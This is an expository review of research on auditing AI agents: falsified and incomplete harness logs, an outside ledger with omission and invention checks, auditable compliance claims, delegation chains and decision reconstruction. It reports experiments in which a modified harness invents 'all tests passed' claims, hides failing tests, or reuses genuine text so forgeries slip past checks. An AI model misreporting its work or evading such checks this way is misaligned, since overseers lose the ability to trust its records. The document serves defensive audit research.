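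Schneier and Kelsey, who developed these methods, wrote that no security measure can protect entries made after an attacker takes control, because from then on the machine will log whatever the attacker wants. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, which Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey likewise wrote that cryptographic audit logs "only work if the logging machine is honest" when it writes the entries.

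That condition was reasonable for the machines Schneier and Kelsey had in mind, which they expected to be trustworthy until someone broke in. It is harder to accept for an AI agent, because an auditor may have doubts about the harness itself or the firm that configured it.

Dai and colleagues tested the limitation on aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then modified the agent to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph, which the model never wrote, stating that all the tests had passed. The hash chains were valid in all 28 runs.

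A log can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, and found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 out of 28 runs. The logs contained nothing false and appeared complete, but 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing.

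SWE-agent refused the calls missing from its log, so an auditor who only wants to know what it did to the files loses little. But the log could badly mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model tried to do. Suppose the document agent's model issued calls to send two emails in one reply, one of them to opposing counsel, and after the refusal issued only the call for the proper email. A log like SWE-agent's would contain no sign of the first attempt.

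Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses against an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of them, and the problem was much rarer in the other four harnesses.

### What a reader can tell from the log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false log without any outside record. They used five coding harnesses and fourteen short programming tasks. Eight tasks re-created failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software problems from open-source projects. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs.

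Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the logs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. They had to list the steps the agent took, name the fault it was working on, and judge whether anyone had altered the log. For every answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on. Groups of human volunteers did several of the same tasks on smaller samples.

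| Reader | Named the fault | Corroborated evidence, by a fixed rule | Corroborated evidence, by the reader's own account | Altered logs noticed | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

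The models were good at naming the fault. With only the final code, none of them named it in more than 17% of runs, so the extra material helped. But the models did not need the harness's log. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with a record that their test environment had captured from outside, the models still named the fault in 86%, 70% and 73% of runs.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. A quoted passage counted as "corroborated" if it was something other than the agent's own words, such as the output of a tool. This definition is generous, since the same harness records both. Even so, the models overestimated the share of their evidence that met it by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted weren't in the material. Before testing runs driven by GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues predicted a gap of at least 10 points for Claude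 Sonnet 5, and they found a gap of 30.

Passages were counted as corroborated according to a fixed rule, so the result depends on that rule being sensible. Five volunteers checked the rule on 100 quotations and agreed with its result on 82. In most of the other 18, the volunteers couldn't find a passage that the rule had matched word for word.

To test whether readers notice tampering, Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 logs, either removing something, rewriting something, or adding something that never happened. Claude Sonnet 5 detected about half of the changes and raised few false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected far more, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered logs. Human volunteers, judging in groups of three and by majority, detected fewer changes than any of the models.

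False alarms matter a great deal when tampering is rare. If an auditor has 100 logs, ten of them altered, then at the measured rates Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about nine of the altered logs and 38 of the others. Fewer than one in five of the logs it flagged would actually have been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about five altered logs and five unaltered ones, missing half of the tampering.

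Dai and colleagues deliberately made these alterations hard to find, improving their method over five rounds until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Alterations made by a hurried employee would probably leave more traces.

They also asked two of the models directly whether the logs from the modified aider were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could really tell the two kinds apart. They did much better with the invented paragraph about passing tests, which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged in all 14 logs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11. But when asked only what had happened, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time. An auditor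 who uses a model to summarize logs should therefore ask it separately whether the logs seem faithful.

Stronger models might notice more alterations, but if the harness omits something without leaving a trace, no reader can recover it from the log alone.

### Comparing the log with a second record

A second logger that records the run from outside the harness solves part of this problem. Dai and colleagues put theirs at two points that a harness must pass through to do any work.

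The first boundary is between the harness and the model, where a proxy forwards every request and reply and keeps a copy. The second is between the harness and its environment, where the second writer records every process that starts and every file that changes. Later versions also recorded each process's exit code, which indicates whether it succeeded. All these records go into a ledger that the harness cannot edit. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash, so the older techniques still help protect the second record.

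A program then splits the harness's log into small units, each of which is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. It compares them with the ledger in both directions:

- The "query" looks for units that are in the ledger but missing from the log. These are omissions.
- The "reverse check" looks for units that are in the log but not in the ledger. These are inventions or rewritten entries.

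For the document agent, the query would find an omission, such as an email call that the model produced but the harness never logged. The reverse check would find an addition, such as the logged sentence "the partner approved this email" if the model never wrote it. Both checks are necessary because neither can find the other kind of error.

Harnesses also legitimately write some text of their own, such as error messages or a note that the run has ended, so the reverse check needs a list of exemptions for each log format. Dai and colleagues defined these by an entry's position and structure, not its wording, because a dishonest harness could copy exempt wording to get other text past the check. The ledger and the query took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format.

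#### What the comparison found

In the 28 runs where aider wrote falsely, the two checks found every missing reply and every invented paragraph. These cases were easy because Dai and colleagues knew exactly what was false.

The best test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run, then altered copies of 66 logs. Applied to one log at a time, the checks found 64 of the 66 alterations: 19 of 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. To make sure the reverse check wasn't too lenient, they also compared logs from this and an earlier test with the ledger of a different run, and it flagged all 199.

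The query correctly reported missing content in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. It didn't flag four other SWE-agent logs with missing calls, so it can miss omissions even when the ledger has the evidence.

When Dai and colleagues later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, the reverse check again flagged no unaltered logs, this time out of 56. The two checks found 52 of 56 alterations. Five of those 52 detections depend on a correction that Dai and colleagues made, after seeing the results, to how the scoring program read one harness's database.

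An earlier test leaves the rate of false alarms less certain. It used 115 altered logs from all five harnesses, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, and the checks found 109 of the alterations. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs, or about a third. With the full list of exemptions, it flagged one. But they wrote part of that list after reading these logs, so the lower figure does not fairly measure how the check performs on unfamiliar logs.

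Most of the 37 had the same harmless cause. When a run ends, the harness often logs a last tool output that it never sends to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy. Dai and colleagues had already exempted such outputs in one log format, and afterwards extended the exemption to two more. The two tests suggest that the method will produce many false alarms when first used on a new log format. Once the rules have been adjusted to that format, they seem to work well with a different model.

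#### Attempts to get around it

To test whether a harness could use the rules to evade the check, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the relevant ledger entries, and had it add one fabrication to each of 100 logs over two rounds. The check caught all 65 fabrications that contained new text. The other 35 reused genuine material from the same log, and all of them passed because the original check tested only whether the text had ever appeared in the ledger.

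That gap is serious for the document firm because if the model had correctly written "the partner approved this email" about one message, a dishonest harness could copy the sentence next to a different message. After the first round, Dai and colleagues changed one line to prevent the harness from reusing text this way. The stricter check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from cline, whereas the original check had flagged none.

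A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. In another experiment, the harness changed the output of a failing test into a pass before either the model or the log received it. The model side of the ledger therefore contained the same false result, but the environment side had the test program's exit code, which showed a failure. The exit code exposed all 11 cases in which the harness hid a failure, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. At the document firm, the mail gateway's record would similarly expose the harness if it told the model that an email had gone to the outside lawyer but sent it somewhere else.

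### What the second record misses

The final tool output remains a weak point. The model never receives it, so the ledger has only the exit code of the process that produced it, and the reverse check can't detect a change to its text. The one rewrite that the checks missed in the 84-run test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a log's final tool output. This could matter in an ordinary dispute, since people often complain about the last thing an agent did.

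The reverse check doesn't cover the user's request either. The proxy receives what the harness sends to the model, but not what the lawyer typed. If the harness changed the lawyer's words before passing them on, the log and the ledger would match and both would be wrong. To detect the change, the firm would need a separate record made at the chat window.

The method also depends on the harness having no other way to reach the model. Dai and colleagues enforced this by blocking all network access except through the proxy, and no other connection succeeded in the 84 runs. This is easy enough for a coding agent in a closed test environment. An agent that browses the web and uses a dozen online services needs many more outside connections, and each service would need its own second writer.

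It is not yet clear how well the results apply to larger deployments. The experiments covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, in runs of at most seven minutes. Agents now work for hours, often in teams, and condense their history along the way, so the checks would have to sort out many more legitimate differences. Even in these short runs, Cline kept long files in shortened form, and the query reported the missing text in 6 of 28 unaltered logs.

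The overhead looks manageable. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. In the 84-run test, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked. It actually used 2.78 times as much, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the second writer kept each version.

#### The operator and the provider's copy

A ledger outside the harness may still belong to the same firm. In the experiments, the harness could not change the database, but the operator who owned the database could have switched off its protections and rewritten everything. Public timestamps would make it hard to replace old entries unnoticed, but they would not help if the operator had put false entries in the ledger from the beginning.

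The model provider keeps its own copy of each call, which the operator can't rewrite. The provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs matched the ledger, so Dai and colleagues could run both checks using those copies instead of the proxy's, and they got the same findings for every run. An auditor could therefore use the provider's record to test the harness's log, even if the firm's ledger was missing or suspect.

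This works only for what passed between the harness and the model, so it can't confirm that an email went out. The copies can also be incomplete. For the two harnesses that streamed the model's replies, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls, although every returned copy matched. Dai and colleagues collected the 708 copies within 24 hours of the runs, but complaints often arrive much later, when the provider may have deleted its copies.

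## Which claims about an agent its records can settle

The document firm's statement that a person approves every external email is too vague to test, even with all three of the firm's logs intact. It doesn't define "approves" or specify which emails count or what period it covers.

Zhao proposes settling these points before anyone opens the records. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things:

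- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. Specifying them in advance is important because a firm that has already found an email with a click but no grant will be tempted to decide that clicks count.

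For the document firm, Zhao rewrites the statement to say that in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

This claim is narrower than the original statement. It excludes emails without attachments, although their text can also disclose a client's secrets, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A client who read "a person approves every external email" might reasonably have expected more, so Zhao advises firms to put a claim in auditable form before publishing it.

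### Supported, contradicted and undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in its scope, and each of those actions complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that was missing.

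*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) already uses a third value, treating each fact that a policy depends on as true, false or unknown, because real logs are often incomplete. *Operational Identity* (2026) gives an indeterminate verdict the same standing as no examination, and warns that reporting it together with passes would let a system that nobody can examine appear compliant. For example, auditors could truthfully say they found no violations at a firm that had lost all its logs.

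If an undecidable verdict carries no penalty, a firm with something to hide is better off with poor records. Zhao partly addresses this by having the auditor report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. A firm's clients could go further and require it to keep its grant log for a year. The auditor could then establish a breach of that rule even if the approvals could not be checked because the log was lost.

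Zhao adapts much of this from financial assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, a practitioner first checks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. P-7 serves as the criteria. Another standard, ISA 315, distinguishes occurrence (recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's in both directions tests both.

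Zhao leaves out several other parts of assurance practice, including sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters). Both would be awkward to apply to a claim about every email. A sample with no exceptions can't support such a claim, though a single exception would contradict it. If 1% of a large number of emails had no grant, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

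### The March emails

Zhao invented five sets of evidence about March to show how the verdict depends on the records.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's tool list and its approval settings | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded a prior approval | This email complied |
| C: email tx-23 | A click in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
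| D: email tx-31 | No grant named in the agent's entry, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E: a fourth email | A delivery from the agent's account, but no entry in a signed agent log and no matching grant | Undecidable for this email |

In state A, the auditor learns that the agent could email any domain, but not what it sent in March.

The records in State B show one compliant email. The server recorded that a user called Alvarez had approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 on 4 March. Four seconds later, the gateway logged delivery to the recipient named in the grant, and the hash it calculated from the attachment matched. Because this finding covers only one email, the auditor would have to match every other delivery to a grant in the same way to support the March claim.

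Email tx-23 went to `press@example.net` on 6 March. The agent's log records a confirmation under Alvarez's account without naming a grant, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the email. This one email is enough to contradict the claim about the whole month. But it doesn't show that Alvarez sent it unintentionally. Alvarez may have read the document, wanted the press to have it and clicked "confirm", and the email would still have broken P-7.

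Email tx-31 also has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

The signed, hash-chained log in state E passes every integrity check but contains three emails, while the gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell a person's email from the agent's.

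Zhao has not tested the method on real auditors or real logs, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better verdicts. Zhao suggests testing this by planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often the method gives the correct verdict.

### Why a confirmation is not a grant

An agent may pause and ask its user to confirm an action. Kasselman (2026) states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. An IETF working group has since adopted this July 2026 draft and replaced it with its own version.

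The main difference is who can create the record. To obtain a grant, the agent sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user signs in and approves the request. The server gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, the credential it presents to the mail service. The user could instead approve the request through a notification on a phone. Either way, the agent never handles the user's password. A harness that is faulty or built to deceive can write "confirmed by Alvarez" in its own log at any time, but it can't make the server record an approval that nobody gave.

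A grant must also be specific. Kasselman notes that access tokens often permit more than a single transaction needs, and a grant that allowed the agent to "send email" would cover tx-23 as well as tx-19. P-7 avoids this by requiring the grant to name the recipient and the attachment's hash. Suppose Alvarez approves sending a summary to the outside lawyer, and the harness then attaches the settlement draft. The gateway calculates the hash of the file it delivers, which won't match the one in the grant. If the gateway compared the hashes before delivery, as Zhao recommends, it could stop the email.

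Kasselman also describes grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf, using only its own credentials and without involving a person. P-7 excludes these grants, and an auditor who only counted entries in the grant log could mistake them for approvals.

Even a specific grant doesn't show that the approver understood it. People can't read a hash, so if the approval page shows only a file name, Alvarez may approve a document without knowing what it contains. One possible remedy is to require a separate approval for every email. Zhao prefers a single grant for a defined batch, because separate approvals may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. An auditor can check the batch grant just as well, but it's not obvious that people read a list of twenty documents more carefully than twenty separate requests.

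### Chains of delegation

Agents often pass work to other agents. Suppose the document agent now hands its emails to a separate mail agent. The chain runs from the lawyer to the document agent, then to the mail agent, then to the email tool.

Nian and colleagues measure how much of such chains a record preserves, working back from the component that carried out an action towards the person who requested it. Attribution completeness is the share of policy-relevant actions taken for which the auditor can recover the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the part the auditor can recover.

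Suppose the mail agent sends ten emails, each with a chain of four. The records identify the entire chain for six of them, but only the email tool and the mail agent for the other four. Attribution completeness is 6/10, or 0.6, and the average depth is (6 × 4 + 4 × 2)/10, or 3.2.

Recoverable length is the length of the unbroken chain in the log, traced back from the tool. If the log names the tool, the document agent and the lawyer but omits the mail agent, the recoverable length is one. Knowing that the lawyer started the task is still useful, but the auditor can't tell whether the mail agent passed the request on faithfully or changed the recipient.

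Current tools record the end of the chain better than the beginning. Aegis, which checks calls before they run, records the immediate executor and some session context, but not the full chain above the executor. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem, particularly where agents built on different frameworks have no common log format.

A complete chain also doesn't establish that each link had permission for what it did. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish holding a credential from having authority for a specific action. The mail agent's credential may work for any address, even though the lawyer allowed emails only to outside counsel. Asor (2026) proposes that each step must use only authority granted at the step before, and that the component enforcing this rule must be able to verify it. *SARC* (2026)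 similarly limits an agent to the intersection of the permissions along its chain. If the document agent may pass on only summaries, the mail agent may send only summaries, and only to outside counsel.

To check this afterwards, an auditor needs a record of what each party handed on. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a delegation record that lists the giver, the receiver, the permission and its expiry. Another record would cover each change in permissions, so that an auditor could work out which ones were in force at any moment. Services would record requests as they arrived, because an agent's own records can't provide proof that binds it in a dispute with an outsider.

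In their own examples, an agent called `agent-42` uses a permission to write to a user's calendar, then gives a sub-agent permission to send email. None of the sample records shows where `agent-42` got the email permission. The samples are only illustrations, and the agent might hold another grant, but an auditor would need to see that grant before deciding whether the delegation obeyed Asor's rule.

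Tokens can carry some of this evidence. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the existing standard a token can list earlier actors, but only for information. The paper proposes two stronger options. The authorization server could attest to the chain, which requires trusting the server, or each actor could also sign its own step. With either option, a valid token proves only the path it describes. If the document agent gave the same task to two mail agents in parallel, a token from one would not reveal the other.

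Delegation records can also omit the real source of an instruction. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate the path of authority from the path of information. If the agent emailed the press because of a hidden instruction in a document, the chain of authority from the lawyer to the email tool could still be correct, and the auditor would need the contents of the prompts to discover what had happened.

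### Two histories with the same log

An unrecorded email limits what any auditor can conclude. To prove this, Zhao defines a sound rule as one that returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The table shows two possible histories of the document agent, and the claim to be judged is that every email had a valid grant.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
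| Emails sent | a and b, both with grants | a and b with grants, c without |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |
| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |

The same reasoning applies to a missing entry as to a missing field. A rule that uses only the agent's log must return the same verdict for both histories, and "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong for one of them. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma, and it holds for any two histories that leave identical records, if the claim is true in one and false in the other.

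Three consequences follow:

- **Coverage.** Suppose the agent could always have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record. Then no sound rule can ever support the claim. If the claim is true, there is another possible history with the same records and one extra email, in which it is false.
- **Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment, but only the agent's team records the approvals. For any history in which a person approved an email, there is another with the same records in which nobody did, so a sound rule can't support the claim.
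- **Integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints for the agent's log can't justify "supported" either, since they don't reveal an omitted email.

The gateway separates the two histories in the table, because only History 2 leaves an entry for c. That entry alone doesn't settle the claim, since c might have had a grant. But if the grant log is complete and contains no grant for c, the claim is false in every history that fits the records.

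A claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. To contradict the March claim, the auditor needs only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete grant log for the time when someone could have approved it, even if the rest of the month's records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email and evidence that there were no others. If the rule were that no document may go to the press, the auditor could contradict the claim without the grant log.

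The three conditions are necessary for support, but not always sufficient. For example, a gateway provides full coverage only if the agent can't send email any other way.

### When the records themselves are false

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never record an action the agent didn't take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

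All of these assumptions can fail. Dai and colleagues made a harness add false text to its own log, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. Brandes also points out that a false record can pass every automatic format check. One widely used kind, which tests whether a record has the required fields, accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty.

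The lemma doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. If people can also invent entries, more histories become possible, but any two histories that left the same records before still do, so the three consequences remain true. However, a finding that a claim is contradicted or supported can fail. The next table covers the main cases, comparing the finding against tx-23 with a finding for another month in which every email from the agent's account matched a grant.

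| What is wrong with the records | "Contradicted", because of tx-23 | "Supported", for the other month |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log may contain an invented entry | Fails, unless another record shows that the agent sent the email | Survives |
| The gateway's log is missing a delivery | Survives | Fails |
| The grant log is missing a grant | Fails | Survives |
| The grant log contains a false grant | Survives | Fails |

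Oddly, the top row implies that tx-23 may be undecidable. The gateway's log establishes that the email left the firm, but people can use the agent's account too, so the only evidence that the agent sent it is the agent's own log. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against its own agent, but an employee who had leaked the document would have a strong reason to make it look as if the agent did. If an employee could realistically have done this, tx-23 should be treated as undecidable until the gateway's records identify the sending program.

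"Supported" doesn't have this weakness, as long as the agent had no other account to send from. If every email sent from the agent's account with an attachment matched a grant, it doesn't matter whether the agent or a person sent each one, or what the agent's log contained.

The grant log deserves the most protection, because a missing grant can make an approved email look like a violation and a false one can hide a real violation. Someone who discovered tx-23 before the audit could add a backdated grant to make the email appear to comply. Regularly checkpointing the grant log with an outsider would expose that change, but not a false grant that the server had recorded before the email went out.

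The assumption about accounts is also easy to violate, since people share passwords and leave computers unlocked. Kasselman recommends phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as passkeys, which would make it harder for a stranger to approve a grant but can't stop Alvarez from asking an assistant to click "approve".

If all the parties lie together, no method based on the firm's records will work. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle collusion across all roles, or a service that refuses to record what it received.

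### Three common claims

Companies often make broad claims about their logs and approvals, and the same method shows how far each one can go.

"Every action is logged" is too broad a claim to support for most agents. The auditor would need an independent record that every relevant action must reach, and would have to check that record and the agent's log for entries missing from either. The mail gateway provides such a record for external emails, but there may be none for files that the agent reads inside its own harness. The firm should therefore limit the claim to the kinds of action that an independent record covers, and define "action". SWE-agent's logs omitted tool calls that the harness had refused to run, which would contradict the claim only if attempts count as actions. Even for emails, the auditor can't rule out that one bypassed every recorded path.

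In the March case, the fourth email would leave this claim undecidable, because the log is missing an action if the agent sent the email, but not if a person did.

The claim "A person approves everything" depends heavily on what "approves" means. Under P-7, tx-23 contradicts the claim. The firm could avoid the contradiction by adopting a looser policy that counts a click in the chat window as approval. But only the agent's own interface records those clicks, so no auditor could support the new claim. To make it supportable, the firm has to send approvals through the authorization server or another system that the agent's team doesn't control.

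Signatures and hash chains make changes to a log detectable but don't prevent them, so no firm can accurately call its logs "tamper-proof". In the March case, the firm itself could have changed the agent's log without detection, because no outsider held a checkpoint of it. With an outside checkpoint, the firm could support a more modest claim, such as "nobody has changed any entry from March since we sent the final hash to our outside lawyer on 31 March". To show that the log was complete on that date, the firm would still need the gateway's records.

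## Reconstructing a single decision from surviving evidence

Zhao's auditor could judge the March emails from a precise policy and three tidy logs. After most real incidents, an investigator has only what survived, such as part of a conversation, some cloud provider records and a few screenshots. Reconstruction means turning these fragments into an account of one decision and identifying which parts of the account they can't support.

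### From fragments to one decision

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, divides the work into six stages. For one of the document agent's emails, the investigator would:

1. Collect the fragments, such as the prompt, the gateway's delivery entry, the grant, the policy and the agent's tool list, and convert them to a common format.
2. Put them in order, using timestamps or explicit links between entries.
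3. Join them into a chain that connects the email to the request behind it, leaving out any fragment that nobody can attribute.
4. Find where this decision ends and the next one begins.
5. Check what the evidence establishes about the decision, such as who acted and under which policy.
6. Report the result for each property, and name the kind of record that would fill each gap.

For the first stage, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites a forensic study that sorts an agent's traces into context, configuration, execution, interaction with the model, and scheduling. This is a useful checklist because it includes records that are easy to forget, such as scheduling records, which could show that a timer, rather than a person, started a run.

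Events recorded on different machines are hard to order because the machines' clocks can disagree. For email tx-19, the server recorded the approval only four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery. If the gateway's clock was five seconds ahead of the server's, the email left before the approval and broke P-7. An explicit link is safer than a timestamp. If the gateway's entry contains the grant's identifier, the grant must already have existed when the gateway wrote the entry.

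### Joining fragments without guessing

An investigator can also link fragments in a way that is probably right but that the evidence doesn't support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated bank. An agent reads a bill and sends money to the account number on it. In its saved explanation, the agent cites a source called `in-3`. The investigator has the tool log and the explanation, but not the table that matches `in-3` to a record. The agent probably cited the bill, since that is the only earlier record in the log that contains the account number. But the evidence doesn't establish this, because `in-3` could also be the user's request or another document.

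Yun and colleagues gave two models 64 cases of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified which earlier records contained the relevant value in all 64. But in 28 cases, nobody could tell without the table which record the agent had cited, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Reader, on those 28 cases | Unsupported answers without the table | Of these, correct by luck | Supported answers with the table | Unsupported answers with the table |
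|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 22 | 24 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21 | 12 | 21 | 5 |

A test that only compared answers with the full record would have credited Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 22 findings it had no basis for. Asking a second model wouldn't have solved the problem, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. A simple program that matched text and looked up identifiers answered or abstained correctly every time, so investigators should probably use such a program to establish these links.

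Yun and colleagues removed the tables deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. All the cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Still, a harness that gives its inputs short labels should save the list of labels with the log, since this takes little effort.

### What an outsider may ask

After joining the fragments, the investigator can check whether they are enough to answer the question. Solozobov argues that sufficiency depends jointly on the question (Q), the property of the decision it concerns (P), and the surviving evidence (E). The relation S(Q, P, E) holds if the evidence is enough to establish that property for that question.

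A log that is sufficient for one question can therefore be useless for another. If a tool firewall such as Aegis recorded that it allowed a database command, the record would establish the firewall's decision, but not what the command did to the database. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a question can be answered from a log because the log exists.

The method covers seven properties: the inputs, the policy, who acted and on whose authority, the authorization envelope, the reasoning, the action, and the state of affairs afterwards. Each property falls into one of five categories:

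- Fully fillable: the evidence establishes the property.
- Partially fillable: there is some evidence, but part of it is missing.
- Structurally unfillable: the surviving records contain no evidence of the property, perhaps because the system never recorded it.
- Opaque: the property exists, but an outsider can't inspect it.
- Conflicting: the sources disagree.

Solozobov's software assigns the first four categories but can't yet detect conflicts. It always classifies the model's reasoning as opaque.

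The authorization envelope is meant to stand in for that reasoning. It consists of the inputs the model had, the constraints in force and the actions available to it. For tx-23, the envelope would include the prompt, P-7 and a tool that could email any address. An auditor can use it to determine whether the agent stayed within its limits, even if the auditor doesn't know why the agent chose to email the press. Solozobov thinks trying to reconstruct the reasoning as well would confuse governance with explanation.

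This is reasonable for questions about compliance, but the envelope is less helpful for assigning responsibility. If the model had read a hidden instruction, the envelope would contain it but wouldn't show that the instruction caused the email.

### Scoring completeness

Solozobov turns the seven ratings into a single score:

completeness = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

The weight w is 1 for a fully fillable property, 0 for a structurally unfillable one, and 0.5 by default for a partially fillable one. An opaque property also gets 1, because the authorization envelope takes its place.

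Solozobov applied the method to 140 synthetic scenarios. Of these, 120 involved agents, with 20 for each combination in the table. The other 20 involved a conventional automated system with an explicit decision point. "Across systems" means that the run extended beyond the main platform, such as into a browser or an external tool server.

| Setup | Completeness within one system | Completeness across systems | Boundary score within one system | Boundary score across systems |
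|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic baseline | 100% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The boundary score measures how well the software found where each decision began and ended. It is an F1 score, ranging from 0 to 1, that combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of reported boundaries that were real. The software looks for four signals: a large change in the system's state, a tool call, a human intervention, and the activation of a policy rule.

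These signals worked badly when several agents operated within one system, where the score was 0.13. Solozobov attributes this to agents repeatedly delegating to one another, which makes the software report a boundary at almost every tool call. Suppose the document agent reads three files, writes a summary and hands it to the mail agent, which checks the address and sends it. An investigator could regard this as one decision or as several. Real runs don't come with a correct set of boundaries, so the software reports a confidence level for each boundary.

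The score was higher across systems, at 0.46. According to Solozobov, this was because gaps in the records removed some of the false signals, not because the evidence was better.

#### How much the scores mean

Solozobov wrote both the synthetic scenarios and the software that rated them, so these percentages don't estimate how well investigators could reconstruct real decisions. The software contains rules that lower the ratings for certain types of system, so the low scores for several agents partly reflect what Solozobov already expected, as the paper acknowledges. The authorization envelope was fully fillable in all 140 scenarios because each included a configuration snapshot.

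The scores are also too high because every scenario gets a full point out of seven for reasoning, which nobody can inspect. The next table shows four of the scores recalculated, first with reasoning counted as zero and then with it left out and the total divided by six.

| Case | As published | Opaque counts as zero | Reasoning left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic baseline | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
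| Single agent, one system | 85.0% | 70.7% | 82.5% |
| Several agents, across systems | 53.6% | 39.3% | 45.9% |
| Three public incidents | 57.1% | 42.9% | 50.0% |

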